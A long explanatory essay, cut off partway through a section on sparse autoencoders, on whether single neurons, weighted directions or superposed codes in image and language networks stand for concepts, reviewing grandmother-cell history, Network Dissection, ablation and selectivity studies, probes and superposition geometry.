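# Concepts inside neural networks: whether units, directions or groups of units stand for objects, and whether they can be named and reused

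## What would count as a concept inside a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the arrangement of the steps, but the numbers inside them (the weights) come from training, in which an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right on a large set of examples. A trained network may recognise cars very well even though nobody wrote a rule for recognising them. The question is whether anything inside the network then stands for a car.

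There are four main answers to what would count as a network's concept of a car. It could be a single number that rises when a car is in view and stays low otherwise. If no single number does this, it could be a particular weighted mixture of many numbers that does, or a pattern that recurs in some group of numbers. Or the network may contain nothing about cars until a researcher's method constructs it.

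*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised again in other instances and contexts. By this definition, "financial institution" is a concept if the same information turns up in a sentence about mortgages and in one about a robbery. The word "bank" does not qualify, because it can also mean a river's edge.

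Under this definition, a network can have a concept that people have no word for. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so the set of human concepts changes over time ("smartphone" was not one a century ago). He also points to evidence that image networks pick up predictive textures that people do not use. Such a texture can still be a concept for the network, but without a word to check it against, a researcher needs other reasons to count it as one concept rather than several.

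### Layers, directions and ways to interfere with them

A network computes in stages called **layers**, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list. For a photograph of a cup, the numbers in an early layer might track edges and those in a later layer the whole cup. A **unit** is one entry in the list, either a neuron or, in an image network, a channel (one small filter applied across the whole picture). One unit might have the value 4.0 for the cup photograph and 0 for a photograph of a dog.

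An **activation vector** lists the activation of every unit in a layer for one input. In a layer of three units, a photograph of a cup might give (4.0, 0.3, 1.2). Language models have one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and many image models have one per patch of the picture.

A **direction** is a fixed weighting of all the units in a layer. Projecting a vector onto it means multiplying each unit's value by its weight and adding up the results. For the cup photograph, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give 2.6. A **subspace** is the set of all the vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. If one direction stands for "how red" and another for "how bright", the subspace is a plane, and dark red and pale pink are different points on it.

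Three tools do most of the work in what follows.

- A **probe** is a small classifier that learns to read a given property from activation vectors. Give it the vectors for a thousand photographs, half of them with cups, and it finds the weighting that best separates the two halves. A linear probe of this sort is itself a direction.
- **Ablation** removes a unit, a direction or a subspace from the activity to see what the network can no longer do, for example whether it still labels the kitchen photograph "cup".
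- **Steering** adds a direction to the activity, or fixes its value. If someone adds the supposed cup direction to the vector for an empty table, the caption should start to mention a cup.

Some researchers, including Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for any single number computed from the input, including directions. The narrower sense, a single neuron or channel, is more useful here because part of the dispute is whether single neurons and channels stand for objects.

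### Three codes for the same objects

A toy layer has only two units, A and B, and its input pictures may contain a cup, a ball or a key. The three examples below show how the pair of values (A, B) could stand for these objects.

| In the picture | One unit per object | One direction per object | One region per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | near (2, 2) |
| Ball | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | near (1, 1) |
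| Cup and ball | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | no obvious place |
| Key | no unit left | overlaps with the others | near (3, 3) |

In the first code, you can tell whether there is a cup by looking only at unit A, but two units can represent only two objects.

In the second code, neither unit stands for anything on its own. B is 1 for a cup alone and 1 for a ball alone, and A is 0 when both are there, as it is when the table is empty. But weighting A and B by (0.5, 0.5) gives 1 whenever there is a cup and 0 for a ball alone, and (−0.5, 0.5) does the same for the ball. This code is the first one rotated by 45 degrees and stretched, so it carries the same information. A third direction could be added for the key, but it would interfere somewhat with the other two. This arrangement is called superposition.

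In the third code, no single weighting of the two units singles out the cup. In every direction, the cup's number lies between the ball's and the key's (or all three coincide), so the cup never gets the top score. The code represents the cup by having both units near 2. Adding the vectors for two objects also doesn't represent both, because the ball's vector plus the cup's vector is (3, 3), which means "key". A network with this code would need some other way to register a cup and a ball in one scene.

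### Grandmother cells

The debate over whether one unit or many stand for a concept began in brain science, before today's networks, and partly as a joke. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to Jerry Lettvin, who told students at MIT around 1969 about a fictitious neurosurgeon who had found about 18,000 neurons that responded only to a mother, whether in the flesh, stuffed, upside down or in caricature. The surgeon removed all of these neurons from the brain of Portnoy, a Philip Roth character preoccupied with his mother. Portnoy could still remember the blintzes he used to eat, but not who had cooked them, and the surgeon went on to study grandmother cells.

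Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same thing in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to more and more specific shapes, and Konorski proposed that cells at still higher stages respond to faces, hands and places. He also drew on patients who could no longer recognise one category of thing after a brain injury.

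The rival view is population (or ensemble) coding. One cell responds somewhat to wrinkles, another to white hair, and a third to several different old women, and only the pattern across all of them is unique to one's grandmother. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) applied the contrast to artificial networks. A "local" scheme gives each entity its own computing element, while a "distributed" scheme represents each entity as a pattern over many elements, each of which helps represent many entities.

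Recordings from brains do not clearly support either side. Gross and his colleagues found cells in monkeys that fire selectively to faces and hands, but even the most selective face cells usually respond, if more weakly, to a variety of faces. The best-known human case is a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it did not respond when she stood next to Brad Pitt, but it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, so "Jennifer Aniston" is evidently not quite the right name for what it detects.

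*Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) raises a different objection. No patient has been reported to lose the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object, which suggests that grandmother cells have no causal role. This evidence seems weaker than it sounds, because if thousands of redundant cells stand for one grandmother, an injury would have to damage nearly all of them and spare their neighbours to cause such a loss.

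### Four tests for a concept code

With an artificial network anyone can perform the surgeon's operation, as often as they like and with perfect aim. That makes it possible to ask of any candidate code:

1. **Selectivity**: does it respond to the concept and to little else?
2. **Use**: does the network's output depend on it?
3. **Name**: does a description of it hold on new inputs?
4. **Reuse**: does the same code do the same job in new contexts?

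Freiesleben's own standard for whether part of a model represents a concept requires only the first two conditions. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the prediction.

Carrying information about an object is too weak a requirement for a concept. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, gives the example of the retina. Its signals contain the information needed to tell a cup from a dog, but in a form that no simple readout can extract. The review distinguishes between information that is present, information that is usable, and information that the system actually uses. Many probe results fail to show that the network uses the information they detect.

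A direction can be readable without the model using it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked for a birth-year direction in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted a weighted sum of the 4,096 units at one layer to the true year. An ordinary least-squares fit predicted the year well, with a mean squared error of 0.067 on a scale where the variance of the years is 1. To test whether the model used the direction, they took the activity for one person (born in the 1920s, say), replaced its value along the direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. It barely moved, and the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention.

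The model does have a direction that matters for birth years. When the researchers penalised large weights in the fit (ridge regression), the new direction read the year less accurately, at 0.251, but cut the intervention error to 7.1. The explanation is a short formula. Along each principal component of the activity (the uncorrelated directions in which it varies), the fitted weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

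where cov is the component's covariance with the birth year, σ² its variance, λ the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. With λ = 0, a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny accidental covariance, and the probe ends up reading whispers that the network ignores.

The 0.067 figure is somewhat unreliable because Emneby and colleagues held out no prompts for testing, and 4,096 weights can fit a good deal of noise in 8,000 examples. But they found the same failure in a toy network where they had enumerated every possible input sequence up to length eight, so sampling noise cannot fully explain it.

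*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes experiments in which researchers silenced neurons and found little relationship between a neuron's selectivity for a class and its importance to the network. Such results depend partly on which output is measured. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing a unit selective for beds lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on some classes, including "bedroom" and "youth hostel", fell by more than 10%. So when an experiment seems to show that a network doesn't use a unit, the reason may only be that the experimenter measured the wrong output.

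Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to split the probe's direction into smaller learned directions, or features. A small share of the features that the probe weighted most also ranked high for their influence on the model's answer. Ablating these shared features flipped the True/False answer on 13% to 27% of statements, against 6% for features that ranked high only in the probe and 1% for random ones, so the model does use the shared features. In a run on 800 statements, though, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the answers did not become more accurate. The shared features seem to support answering "True", whether or not the statement is true, so "honesty" would be a bad name for them.

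Oikarinen and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a unit is tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is on for only the first three. We can also suppose that the network relies on it. Someone who looked only at the pictures that turn the unit on could name it "animal", since all three show animals, but the unit is off for the bear. "Dog" is too narrow, because the unit is also on for the cat. Each name can be scored by overlap, which is the number of pictures where the name applies and the unit is on, divided by the number where at least one of the two holds. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. But six pictures are a small test, and even "pet" might prove too broad if the unit were tested on a goldfish.

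A pattern of activity can have an accurate name without being reused wherever the concept appears. Hinton and colleagues describe a network that stores the fact that chimpanzees like onions, using one group of units for the agent (who does the liking) and another for the patient (what is liked). Within the agent group, chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, so learning a new fact about chimpanzees also changes what the network predicts for gorillas. But if the next sentence is about a zookeeper who likes chimpanzees, the chimpanzee is represented in the patient group, on different units. Nothing attached to the first pattern, which may be accurately named "chimpanzee as agent", carries over automatically.

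Some philosophers would also require that a code be capable of being wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding with three criteria: the activity carries information about something, the system uses that information for its task, and the activity could in principle misrepresent it. Misrepresentation can be hard to identify. If a "cat" unit activates for a fox at dusk, the activity could be an error, or the unit could have stood for "cat or fox" all along. The paper leaves out the third criterion, however, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure.

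### Kinds, individuals and mechanisms

A code can pass all four tests and still leave open what sort of thing it stands for. It may be a **kind**, such as "car", or an **individual**, such as the particular car at the kerb. Lettvin's story turns on this difference: Portnoy could still conceive of "mother" in general but had lost "my mother". (The joke is not quite consistent. The surgeon had picked cells that responded to any mother, however displayed, which sounds like a code for the kind, and their removal wiped out the individual.)

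Hinton and colleagues suggest one way for a network to represent both a type and its instances. Part of the activity pattern is the same for every ape and represents the type, while the rest varies between apes and represents the instance. However, their instances are chimpanzees and gorillas, which are themselves kinds, and adding detail to a description does not by itself make it represent an individual. For example, two identical red cars parked side by side fit the same detailed description. To distinguish them, a network must also record which attributes belong to which car, which is called binding.

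A **mechanism** is a computation that turns some represented facts into others. In a network that predicts where a thrown ball will land, the codes for the ball's position and speed represent facts about it, and the step that combines them into the next position is a mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe mechanisms in terms of circuits, which are sets of components and connections that jointly produce some behaviour.

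In Freiesleben's example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active every time the network adds and if removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it used to get right. The second condition is needed because a unit that is active at every plus sign meets the first but may not help work out the answer.

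## The case that single units stand for objects

The best evidence for this position comes from networks that learned about objects without any object labels. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a copy of the 2010s image network VGG-16 that was trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort", "kitchen" and "runway". One unit near the end of the network was active mainly where there was an airplane, and other units responded to snow, trees and people's heads.

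Training might produce units that stand for objects because it is efficient to detect an object once and reuse the result. An airplane, for example, is good evidence for "runway", "hangar" and "airfield", so a network can use one airplane detector for all three. A single unit is a natural place to keep the result, since the next layer can use it directly.

People may see what they want to see in the pictures that activate a unit most. Showing that single units stand for objects therefore requires a way of scoring units that doesn't depend on a researcher's judgment, and evidence that the network relies on the units that score well.

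### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a scoring method of this kind. Each unit in a convolutional network produces a grid of values, one for each position in the picture, so you can ask where the unit is active as well as whether it is. The 2020 version of the method has four steps:

1. Run a large set of new photographs through the network and find the unit's threshold, which is the value that it exceeds at only 1% of all positions.
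2. In each photograph, mark the region where the unit is above its threshold.
3. Use a second network, trained to outline things in pictures (a segmentation network), to mark the region that each of 1,825 concepts covers. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
4. Measure how well the unit's region overlaps with each concept's region, and label the unit with the concept that scores highest.

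The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. For a unit u and a concept c,

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P(c \text{ is present and } u \text{ is above its threshold})}{P(c \text{ is present or } u \text{ is above its threshold, or both})}$$

where the probabilities run over all positions in all the pictures. This is the same score that "pet" and "dog" received in the six-picture example earlier, except that it counts positions instead of whole pictures.

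The researchers count a score of 4% or more as a match. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because the unit's region always makes up 1% of all positions, however much space the concept takes up. A concept that covers 5% of all positions can't score above 20%, even if the unit is never active outside it. The segmentation network also makes many mistakes (its average IoU on objects is only 23.4%), which can lower a good unit's score.

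The 2017 version used photographs that people had labelled by hand, with a stricter threshold of 0.5%. To check its labels against human judgement, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated each unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image network. People could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels as good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the same paper, most of the matches disappeared when the researchers rotated the layer at random, so the labels seem to depend on the network's own units.

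Among the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, Bau and colleagues found matches for 51 object classes, 22 kinds of part, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units can match the same class, as they do for "airplane". Two layers earlier, they found matches for only 28 object classes but 25 kinds of part.

Unit 150 is the airplane unit, with an IoU of 9.0%. The researchers gave it a harder test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, two of which are airplanes ("airliner" and "warplane"). VGG-16 had not trained on any of these photographs. The researchers counted a picture as an airplane if the unit's highest value anywhere in it was above 23.4. Although the network never had a label for airplanes, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplanes it caught and the share of other pictures it correctly passed over.

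### Removing units and switching them on

To test whether the network uses such units, Bau and colleagues set some of them to zero and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. For "ski resort", the intact network's accuracy was 81.4%. The four units whose removal lowered accuracy most were those for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced it to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy at choosing among all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

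They also removed the other 492 units in that layer, leaving only the 20 most important for ski resorts. The network still got 77.7% on ski resorts, although it could recognise almost nothing else (2.1% across all scenes). On average across scenes, removing a scene's top 20 units brought accuracy on that scene down to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

The researchers chose the 20 units for the damage they do, so some damage was bound to follow. But they ranked the units on training pictures and measured the damage on new ones, so luck in the ranking can't explain much of it. The ranking also didn't use the units' labels, yet the units for snow and mountains still came out at the top for ski resorts. This seems to me the strongest result in favour of the position, though the four units stand for things found at ski resorts rather than for ski resorts themselves.

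Another set of experiments used a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. This one was trained on unlabeled photographs of churches. A generator computes the picture from its units' activity, so changing a unit changes the picture. Bau and colleagues set the 20 units that best matched "tree" to zero. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had been hiding them.

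Switching units on could also add objects, depending on the location. When the researchers activated 20 door units at a spot on a building, the network drew a door there, in a size and style that suited the building. When they activated the same units in the sky or on a tree, almost nothing happened. The units therefore carry a signal that later layers combine with the surroundings, rather than a fixed picture of a door.

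These experiments changed 20 units at a time, and nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help draw trees. In a network that generates kitchen pictures, a single unit that matches windows, unit 314, predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture will have a large window. But the network sometimes draws a large window while unit 314 is inactive.

The most famous candidates for single units that stand for concepts came a year later from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neurons in CLIP that each respond to one subject in several forms, including a "Spider-Man" neuron. OpenAI's announcement, *multimodal neurons*, compared the Spider-Man neuron to a human neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her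 and her written name, but not to other names. A neuron that responds to both a face and a written name must track something more abstract than appearance, because the two don't look alike.

CLIP's training probably explains much of this. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of teaching notes, point out that a model must connect how things look with words in order to match pictures with captions. Feucht still finds it surprising that a single neuron can hold such a connection. But she is wary of the comparison with the brain, where the original findings are in dispute. Gabriel Kreiman, one of the scientists who reported the Halle Berry neuron, now doubts that line of work.

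The evidence for the Spider-Man neuron is also incomplete. It came from collecting the pictures that activate the neuron most and synthesising images that activate it strongly. These methods can show what activates the neuron, but not how often it fails to respond to Spider-Man or responds to something else.

### Hits and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured how well 5,210 units in AlexNet detect objects, using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classifies correctly. They found that a unit can score very well on one measure and poorly on another. One example is a unit that seems to detect monarch butterflies.

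| Measure | What it means | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the 60 pictures that activate the unit most, the share that are monarchs | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity | Average activation for monarchs minus the average for everything else, divided by the sum of the two | 0.92 |
| Hit rate of the top 60 | Share of all 1,241 monarch pictures that are among those 60 | 0.05 |
| Informedness | Share of monarchs above the threshold minus share of other pictures above it, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
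| Wrong alarms | Of the pictures above that best threshold, the share that are not monarchs | over 0.99 |

The unit is an unreliable monarch detector, even though 59 of the 60 pictures that activate it most show monarchs. It doesn't respond at all to 72 of the 1,241 monarch pictures, and its responses to the rest are spread over the whole range of its activity. A high threshold would miss 95% of the monarchs, and a lower one would produce a huge number of false alarms.

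No other unit did much better. For each unit, Gale and colleagues measured the share of a class's pictures that activate it more than every picture outside the class. The best unit in AlexNet reached 8%, where a perfect detector would reach 100%. In two newer networks, none of the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" reached a precision of 0.75, the level at which earlier researchers had started calling units object detectors.

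The figure for wrong alarms looks slightly too high. Gale and colleagues also report that over 99% of the alarms were wrong for their best unit by informedness, another monarch unit, which scored 0.91. With that score, at most 9% of the other pictures, or about 65,000, can be above the threshold. Up to 1,241 monarchs are above it too, so at most about 98% of the alarms can be wrong. But this hardly makes the unit a better detector.

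The airplane unit has the same problem. Its balanced accuracy of 85.6% is an average of two rates, so suppose that both are 85.6%: the unit catches that share of the airplanes and correctly passes over that share of everything else. If all 1,000 ImageNet classes are the same size, 2 pictures in 1,000 are airplanes. In a set of 100,000 pictures, we would then get:

| | Airplanes | Other pictures |
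|---|---|---|
| Unit above its threshold | 171 | 14,371 |
| Unit below its threshold | 29 | 85,429 |

The unit flags 14,542 pictures, and only 171 of them, about 1.2%, contain airplanes. It is right about most pictures of both kinds, but pictures without airplanes are so much more common that its false alarms far outnumber its correct detections.

This refutes the claim that unit 150 is a dedicated airplane detector, in the sense of one that the rest of the network could rely on alone. But the unit is still useful. The chance that a picture shows an airplane is 0.2%, and it is about six times as high when the unit is above its threshold. If a network had four such units with independent errors, and all four were above their thresholds, the chance would be about 71%. The errors of real units surely overlap, so it would take more than four to reach that level, but the next layer takes input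 from hundreds of units at once.

The test also slightly overcounts the unit's false alarms, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. If the unit responds to the jets on the deck of an "aircraft carrier", that counts as a false alarm. A threshold higher than 23.4 would produce fewer false alarms but more misses, as with the monarchs.

Gale and colleagues accept that the meaning of "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They think a reasonable standard might be that the unit responds to most pictures of the object, and that most of the pictures it responds to show the object. On the assumptions above, unit 150 meets the first condition but badly fails the second. They think the monarch unit responds to some unknown feature, perhaps a wing pattern, that is more common in pictures of monarchs than in other pictures.

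Grandmother units exist in some artificial networks. Gale and colleagues describe earlier work by Bowers and others on small networks that had to keep several words in short-term memory. Some units responded to a single letter or word, with no overlap between their responses to it and to the others. When the same kind of network had to handle only one item at a time, no such units appeared. Bowers and his colleagues think this is because patterns spread over many units become ambiguous when you add them together, as when a cup and a ball added up to a key in the third toy code. AlexNet has to name only one thing per picture, so it may never need to avoid this ambiguity. But the memory networks were tiny, and Gale and colleagues say the difference in size could also explain the contrast with AlexNet.

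### Whether selective units matter to the network

Suppose that a unit is fairly selective for one class. It might still matter little to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, argued this on the basis of a selectivity index, the same one that appears as "class selectivity" in the monarch table:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

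Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average for the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class and 1 for a unit active for only one. A unit that is 19 times as active for one class as for the rest has an index of 0.9.

The researchers removed units one at a time from three image networks and measured how much worse each network became. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the damage from removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. The researchers also found that batch normalization, a standard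 training technique, makes units less selective. They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* came out a few months later as a reply to this paper. Besides the bed unit described earlier, it reports a more extreme case, in which removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. With 365 classes of equal size, that drop lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

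In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found that removing more selective units did greater damage to the worst-hit class. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

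The two papers are consistent, since both found that selectivity is a poor predictor of overall damage. The reply also measured the damage to single classes, which better shows whether a network uses its bed unit.

Removing a unit from a finished network has another limitation. The rest of the network developed alongside that unit, so the damage doesn't tell you whether the network needed a selective unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

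$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

With a negative α, training discourages selective units, and with a positive α it encourages them. In ResNet18, a common image network, discouraging selectivity lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. The index could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped below its starting point. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at a high setting.

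The network could have kept its selectivity by moving it from single units to directions across many units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted mixture of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. In the other layers, then, selectivity had not simply moved to other directions.

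This is good evidence that image classifiers can work without class-selective units, but it is weaker evidence against object units. The penalty applied to selectivity for the network's *output classes*, and a snow unit in a scene classifier need not be selective for any one class, because many kinds of scene contain snow. In VGG-16, the units that best matched a concept tended to be important to many scene classes. Morcos and colleagues had warned that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. Also, a network that can work without selective units when selectivity is penalized may still rely on them when it isn't, as the ski-resort experiment suggests.

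### Single neurons in current models

All the networks discussed so far, apart from the memory networks, are convolutional. Today's language models and many image models are transformers, whose neurons are usually in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP computes a long list of neuron activations, then mixes them into a shorter list, which it passes on.

There is less evidence for image transformers. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes the organisation of their neurons as relatively unexplored. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traced sets of connected neurons in image transformers, including a version of CLIP. Removing these sets lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random neurons. So the damage depends on which neurons are removed here too, but the experiment removed whole sets and can't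 show how much any one neuron matters.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for single neurons in language models that stand for concepts, using probes that could read only one neuron at a time. As Feucht and Bau recount, some neurons in the middle layers were good indicators of a general property, such as whether the text is Python code. Many in the early layers were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated phrases. Partly because of such neurons, many researchers switched from studying single neurons to using sparse autoencoders.

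In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues studied how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and not "is". They ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated influence on this choice, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. When they fixed those 200 instead and left the rest alone, the preference almost vanished. By comparison, Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

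The task took about as many sparse autoencoder features as neurons. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse. Arora and colleagues attribute part of the difference to those comparisons using the output of the MLP, after the mixing step, where the same task takes about 100 times as many units. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence removed the rest of the difference.

A second task involves concepts that are closer to objects than singular and plural are. The model is given a city and has to name the capital of its state, for example by going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that handle particular steps, such as going from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. These neurons are meaningful parts of the computation, but each step takes several of them.

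## The case that directions across many units stand for concepts

If one step of a computation uses several neurons, the concept behind it may be a weighted mixture of neurons rather than a single neuron. A mixture can also separate things that both activate a single unit. Unit 35 in a late layer of Inception V3, an image network from the 2010s, is active for pictures of apples and for pictures of sport. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 pictures that activate this unit most and compared the layer's full 2,048-entry activation vectors for them. The apples formed one cluster and the sports another. Each cluster's average vector gives a direction. The pictures with the largest projections on one direction showed apples, and those with the largest projections on the other showed sports scenes. So the layer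 does distinguish apples from sport, but the difference shows only when the other units are included.

The **linear representation hypothesis** holds that networks generally represent features of an input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the wording to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. One practical reason to expect this is that the next layer usually begins by computing weighted sums of the units, so it can extract any feature that lies along a direction in one step.

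The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses. It is probably false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form covers only some features, so no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. The claim is then that a weighted sum of the units' activations, plus a constant, predicts the feature on those inputs with an error below a stated limit.

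Whether a linear probe can find a concept depends heavily on how the concept is defined. In one well-known experiment, a model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes were right 99% of the time about whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, but only 62% to 75% of the time about whether a square held a black or a white piece. The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a weighted sum of activations can't undo that switch. Taken alone, the black-or-white result would look like evidence against the hypothesis.

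### Storing more concepts than units

A layer of n units can have at most n directions at right angles to each other. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model must represent far more than n features. The superposition hypothesis is that networks do this by using directions that overlap.

For example, a layer of two units can hold three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

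$$\text{cup} = (1, 0), \quad \text{ball} = (-0.5, 0.87), \quad \text{key} = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

Suppose the network adds the vectors for the objects in the picture, and projecting the sum onto each object's direction gives the reading for that object.

| In the picture | Activation vector | Cup reading | Ball reading | Key reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cup and ball | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
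| Cup, ball and key | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one object is present, the readings for the two absent objects are negative, and a threshold that turns negative numbers into zero removes them. When two objects are present, both register at half strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel, and the readings are the same as for an empty picture.

This is tolerable if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. If each object appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, only about 1% of the pictures that contain any of the objects contain more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, that share rises to 57%, and the code would often fail.

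Larger layers have much less interference. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors, for example, have 2,304 entries, so two random directions of length 1 typically have an overlap (the projection of one on the other) of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, compared with 0.5 in the toy layer. If 50 other concepts are active at full strength, their errors partly cancel and add up to about 0.15, which is still small enough to separate from a reading of 1 with a threshold. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) gives the same two conditions for superposition, that directions are nearly perpendicular and that few concepts are active at a time.

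Units can be polysemantic without superposition. In the second toy code, where a cup is (1, 1) and a ball is (−1, 1), both units respond to both objects, but the two directions are perpendicular and don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore defines superposition by the geometry of the directions, not by how mixed the units look. It also separates features that a weighted sum can recover from those that need something more. The cup at 120 degrees needs a threshold as well, because a weighted sum can recover at most two thirds of the variation in whether a cup is present. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes how the same additive idea extends to concepts that take up several dimensions.

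### Three ways to find a direction

The most direct method is to train a linear probe. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed training one to tell pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures. They called the probe's direction the **concept activation vector**. Their test, called TCAV, then checks whether the concept matters to a class such as "zebra". For each zebra picture, it calculates whether a tiny step along the stripes direction would raise the network's zebra score:

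$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{zebra pictures whose zebra score would rise}}{\text{all zebra pictures}}$$

A score near 1 means stripes consistently count in favour of "zebra". The score has to be compared with those of random directions, which can also be well above or below one half.

A simpler method is to subtract the average activation vector of the pictures without the concept from the average of those with it. This **difference of means** requires no training. But if most of the striped animals stand on grass, the difference will partly represent grass. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of this kind of contamination when researchers build a direction from a limited set of contrasting examples.

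Both methods require someone to choose the concept and supply examples. A **sparse autoencoder** looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that takes an activation vector x, turns it into a long list of feature activations a, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

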